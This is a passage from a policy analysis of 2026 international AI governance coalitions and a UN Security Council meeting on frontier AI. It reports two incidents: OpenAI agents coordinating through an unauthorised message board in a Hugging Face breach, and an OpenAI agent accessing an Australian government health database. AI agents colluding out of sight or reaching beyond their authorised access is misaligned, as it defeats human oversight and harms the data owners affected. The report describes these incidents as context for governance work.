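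The endorsers range from Iceland to Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, a broader group than the network of AI safety institutes. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Japan were not on the September list. The endorsers could still put pressure on American and Chinese developers that want to sell in their markets. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for this in *Statement*. He welcomed the leaders' appeals but wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and exclude from its market those that fail basic safety requirements. Exclusion would be the kind of penalty that Nordhaus proposes for climate clubs. The Call contains no penalty, which helps to explain why 20 countries could endorse it so quickly.

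Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a second text in Paris. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), but the Dutch government's copy is titled "Paris Declaration", which avoids confusion with the Finnish and Norwegian text. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

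The signatories made three main commitments. The first is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They plan to build on existing frameworks and mention the network of AI safety institutes as a way to make test results comparable across regions.

Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The Paris text thus covers models that are not yet available for use, which the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts. All signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This adds little in countries whose authorities have adopted no such standards.

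The third commitment is to share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories are more cautious about a permanent arrangement, and recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The list of companies that signed is probably the most useful part of the Paris Declaration, because it includes three leading American developers even though the United States did not sign. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are missing from it. Signing also cannot protect a company from pressure from its own government. Only weeks before the declaration, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

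The Paris text cites the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, and five of its nine state signatories had endorsed the Call. The Paris text is weaker than the Call on testing and institutions. The Call's "mandatory" testing became support for independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", and the proposed international institution became a possible mechanism. The Paris text goes further on shutting down models and protecting whistleblowers. One plausible reason for the softer language on testing is that companies had to accept the wording in Paris but not in September. Another is that Britain, France and Japan joined. The Paris declaration has no procedure for adding signatories.

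### Two groups led by the great powers

China's new body has the firmest legal form of the four. Foreign ministers and other representatives signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, which lent the organisation some standing but did not make it part of the UN.

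The ministry counted 29 founding members and named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That makes at least 37 signatories within about two weeks, or 38 if the ministry's figure left out China.

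These later signatures resemble accession because the eight states accepted a text that was already complete. The Chinese announcements describe a signing but set out no conditions for applicants, such as a review of their AI laws, and don't mention joint tests, safety thresholds or inspections. The organisation therefore has a stronger legal basis than the Call but a less specific published programme.

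Southeast Asian countries are divided over the Shanghai organisation. Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam signed its agreement, while Singapore endorsed the Call and helped found the American coalition. ASEAN decides by consensus, so its members will find it harder to agree on which forum should handle AI governance than on digital trade.

The American coalition, Pax Silica, deals with the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories call a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". Seven countries signed in December 2025: the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Hudson Institute, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by the end of January, and India signed in February (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration,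 we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026).

Ten more signatories joined Pax Silica in a single week in June. They included Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August, there were 25 signatories, according to the American technology think tank ITIF (2026).

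Lists of members vary here too. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the alliance's founding states, and Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD as guests. The Dutch probably attended the first summit and signed half a year later.

Pax Silica gained 18 signatories in eight months, while the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement gained two members in more than six years. Joining the digital agreement involves a long and demanding procedure, whereas joining Pax Silica involves signing a short declaration. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, called the coalition "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

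Ten of the early members went further than the others on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The coalition therefore has a committed core and an outer group of states that joined on easier terms, much as Downs and colleagues recommended.

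Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the ten governments proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. None is specifically about testing models for dangerous abilities. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

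Members of Pax Silica presumably expect material benefits, but these are uncertain. In March, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August, the department invited bids for a system to verify cargo passing through Panama and speed up trusted shipments. It mentioned funding of up to $50 million, but the public notice listed a total of $0. The discrepancy may be clerical. Still, the coalition could lose members if it delivers neither the money nor the chips that attracted them.

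### Which states belong to more than one group

The table lists states with confirmed places in at least two of the four groups, plus the United States and China for comparison. The San Francisco Declaration has its own column because only some Pax Silica members signed it.

| Participant | The Call, 21 September 2026 | Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Pax Silica, by August 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 |
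|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Finland, Norway, Bahrain | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | – | Guest | – |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| European Union | Yes, through the Commission's president | – | – | Yes | – |
| Japan, United Kingdom | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
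| United States | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| China | – | – | Yes | – | – |

A dash in the columns for the Call and the two declarations means the state is not on the dated list. In the other two columns, a dash is less certain because several announcements name only some members. Kazakhstan's place in Pax Silica is also based on a single report, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

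Kazakhstan is the only state in the table with ties to both great powers' groups. Its president endorsed the Call, and its deputy prime minister signed the agreement in Shanghai. Japan and the United Kingdom have ties to both the Paris Declaration and the American coalition, but not to China's group. The table omits France and Sierra Leone because their only confirmed membership is in the Paris Declaration.

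At least six states belong to both the Call and Pax Silica. If governments had joined at random, two groups of 20 and 25 drawn from the UN's 193 members would share about 2.6 states (20 × 25 ÷ 193). The Call and the Paris Declaration share five states, compared with about 0.9 expected by chance. These overlaps could reflect a deliberate effort to link the groups, but governments with AI industries and large diplomatic services also join many initiatives, so any two groups that appeal to them will share members.

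Overlapping membership shows that a government saw no bar to signing both texts at the time. It also means that some officials can read the papers of both groups and notice where they conflict, though they may not act on what they find. A trade ministry may handle Pax Silica while a foreign ministry handles the Call, and the two may rarely consult each other. Some governments probably join several groups so that they will belong to whichever one succeeds. Kazakhstan has an obvious reason to do this, since it borders China and Russia and stands to gain American technology.

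Showing influence would take different evidence from showing membership, such as the organisation adopting the Call's language on incident reports after Kazakhstan proposed it in Shanghai. No such case is on record so far, although the organisation was founded in July 2026 and has had little time to adopt anything.

Overlap is also easier when agreements cover different subjects. Germany can ask for mandatory testing of frontier models and also want a secure supply of chips. The Call is more in tension with another American text, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, which 35 countries signed. The signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said at the launch that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". A government that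 signed both would eventually have to decide whether mandatory testing is a strict regulation or a basic precaution.

### The Security Council meeting

The two powers did both attend the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, held on 23 September 2026. France, which held the presidency that month, convened foreign ministers and other senior officials. According to the Center on International Cooperation, French diplomats argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. That week, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

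Recent incidents gave the meeting some urgency. The UN's Scientific Panel had just published an account of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Four outside speakers briefed the Council, and their proposals overlapped more than the governments' did. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

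- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, with secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also asked for ways to verify commitments and for notification of incidents that affect global security.
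- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did, and more use of open-source tools to spread capabilities and control.

All four wanted better incident reporting, which is also part of the Call's second demand and the third Paris commitment. The three company leaders have commercial reasons to prefer one international standard to dozens of national ones, and Delangue's company benefits from open-source AI. But their interests differ, and Bengio has no company to protect, so their agreement on reporting still has some value.

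The governments disagreed more. At this meeting, Michael Kratsios gave the American warning against a drift toward global governance. China's ambassador replied with the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This fit China's long-standing preference for the UN. In a speech to the General Assembly the day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to the Future of Life Institute.

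Unlike any of the coalitions, the Security Council can impose duties on every state. Doing so requires nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China. Several elected members already belonged to a coalition. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had endorsed the Call, and Pakistan had signed the agreement in Shanghai. Their votes would count towards the nine but could not overcome an American veto.

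Amodei's first proposal looks the most realistic for the Council, because states have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. A resolution could require governments to prevent the use of AI for biological weapons without creating a body to supervise AI in general. In 2004, the Council similarly required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Even a narrow resolution would leave the difficult task of checking compliance to national authorities.

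### Steps towards a common body

The Call's third demand is the best textual evidence that the coalitions could lead to a common body. It is addressed to all UN member states and gives the proposed institution recognisable tasks. The Paris signatories then cited the Call, the Security Council meeting and the G7's Hiroshima process as foundations for their work. They also chose to rely on the existing network of AI safety institutes for comparable test results, which makes a competing set of methods less likely. The Center on International Cooperation sees the UN's processes as the place where like-minded coalitions and the US–China deal "might eventually meet".

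Some governments have followed up on the Call. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic–Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states endorsed the Call, so Norway has a good chance of turning the Call's demands into joint work there. Three days after Paris, Norway also signed its bilateral statement with Britain, which includes support for cooperation in multilateral forums (Cabinet Office). Britain was not on the Call's September list, so the statement gave Norway a new partner for part of the same agenda.

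However, the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. They named nobody to draft a plan and set no deadline. The UN's talks on AI, due in May 2027, are the obvious place to submit a plan, but the Call doesn't mention them. The Paris text also moved away from an institution, even though most of its state signatories had asked for one seven weeks earlier. If that pattern continues, each new declaration may have more signatories but weaker requests.

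China's organisation could also be a step towards a common body, since its members say it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Many of its known members are developing countries with little influence in the OECD or the G7. A body that organised their demands could make UN negotiations easier, as the Group of 77 already does. But it could also compete with the UN for these governments' time and money. The founding agreement's reference to the Charter is compatible with either outcome.

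### Hardening into blocs

The view that these coalitions are rival blocs has support from fewer clauses but more direct action. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the United States drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not also join China's framework. Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration contains a comparable demand. If Washington enforced the demand, Kazakhstan, the only link in the table between the two great powers' groups, would have to leave one of them.

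A rule that lets states join only one group can leave those in the middle worse off. Suppose one state values membership of the American group at 3 points and the Chinese group at 2, while its neighbour values them at 2 and 3. If they can join both groups, each state gets 5 points and the groups have two members in common. Under an exclusive rule, the first state joins the American group, the second joins the Chinese one, and each gets 3 points. The groups then have no members in common. The great power that makes the rule might still prefer this outcome if it gains more from denying members to its rival than it loses in goodwill.

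The San Francisco Declaration covers the main American complaints about Chinese policy, including economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers, without naming China. The day after the signing, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in China's state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. The commentary is not a diplomatic reply, but it suggests how China will present Pax Silica to governments that have joined neither side.

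Pax Silica also offers its members benefits they can withhold from outsiders, such as chips, investment and faster customs clearance, so they have an advantage to defend. Safety information is different because a warning about a dangerous model is useful even to a government the sender dislikes.

The blocs do not yet appear settled. The August letter was a draft, and it is unclear from the reports whether every government received the demand or what would happen to one that refused. The San Francisco text does not currently restrict trade. In September, the two powers agreed to exchange views on AI risks and set up a channel for incidents, which they could not do under full separation. States such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which signed in San Francisco, had also endorsed a call for a new international institution that Washington opposes. They evidently did not think that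 joining the American coalition meant adopting American views on governance.

The evidence fits a split by subject better than either reading alone. Governments are dividing over who supplies chips and infrastructure, where a gain for one side can be a loss for the other, but they still use similar language across groups on incident reports and test methods. The division could spread if a government made access to chips conditional on its partners' choices about safety, because those partners could then no longer treat safety and supply as separate questions. For example, an American official might refuse chips to a state that shared test results in Shanghai.

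### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to work through the G20, which includes both powers. It will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction.

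The G20 has members from all four groups. Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye endorsed the Call, France and Japan signed in Paris, and Russia and Indonesia signed in Shanghai. The G20 has also taken up AI principles before, in 2019. But it normally works by consensus, so any member could block a demanding text. Its declarations also create no legal duties, so members would not have to carry out even a weaker text that they all accepted.

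Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, given what Xi and Trump said in Shenzhen. Disclosure and independent checks are harder, since they would require governments to reveal information or let others examine their companies' models. The United States could object that independent checks are the global governance it warned against, and China might object to inspectors from American allies. British negotiators could make progress by leaving checks to national institutes and agreeing only on what counts as an incident. The resulting Compact would be smaller than the one Burnham described, but the US–China channel and Singapore's proposed reporting pilot could both use it.

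Britain's position may complicate the talks. It belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks before Burnham's speech, so China has reason to doubt that it is neutral. It also has little domestic law to offer as a model. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Waiting avoids rules that a later agreement would contradict, but other governments may hesitate to accept independent checks from a host that cannot yet compel developers to submit models to its own testers.
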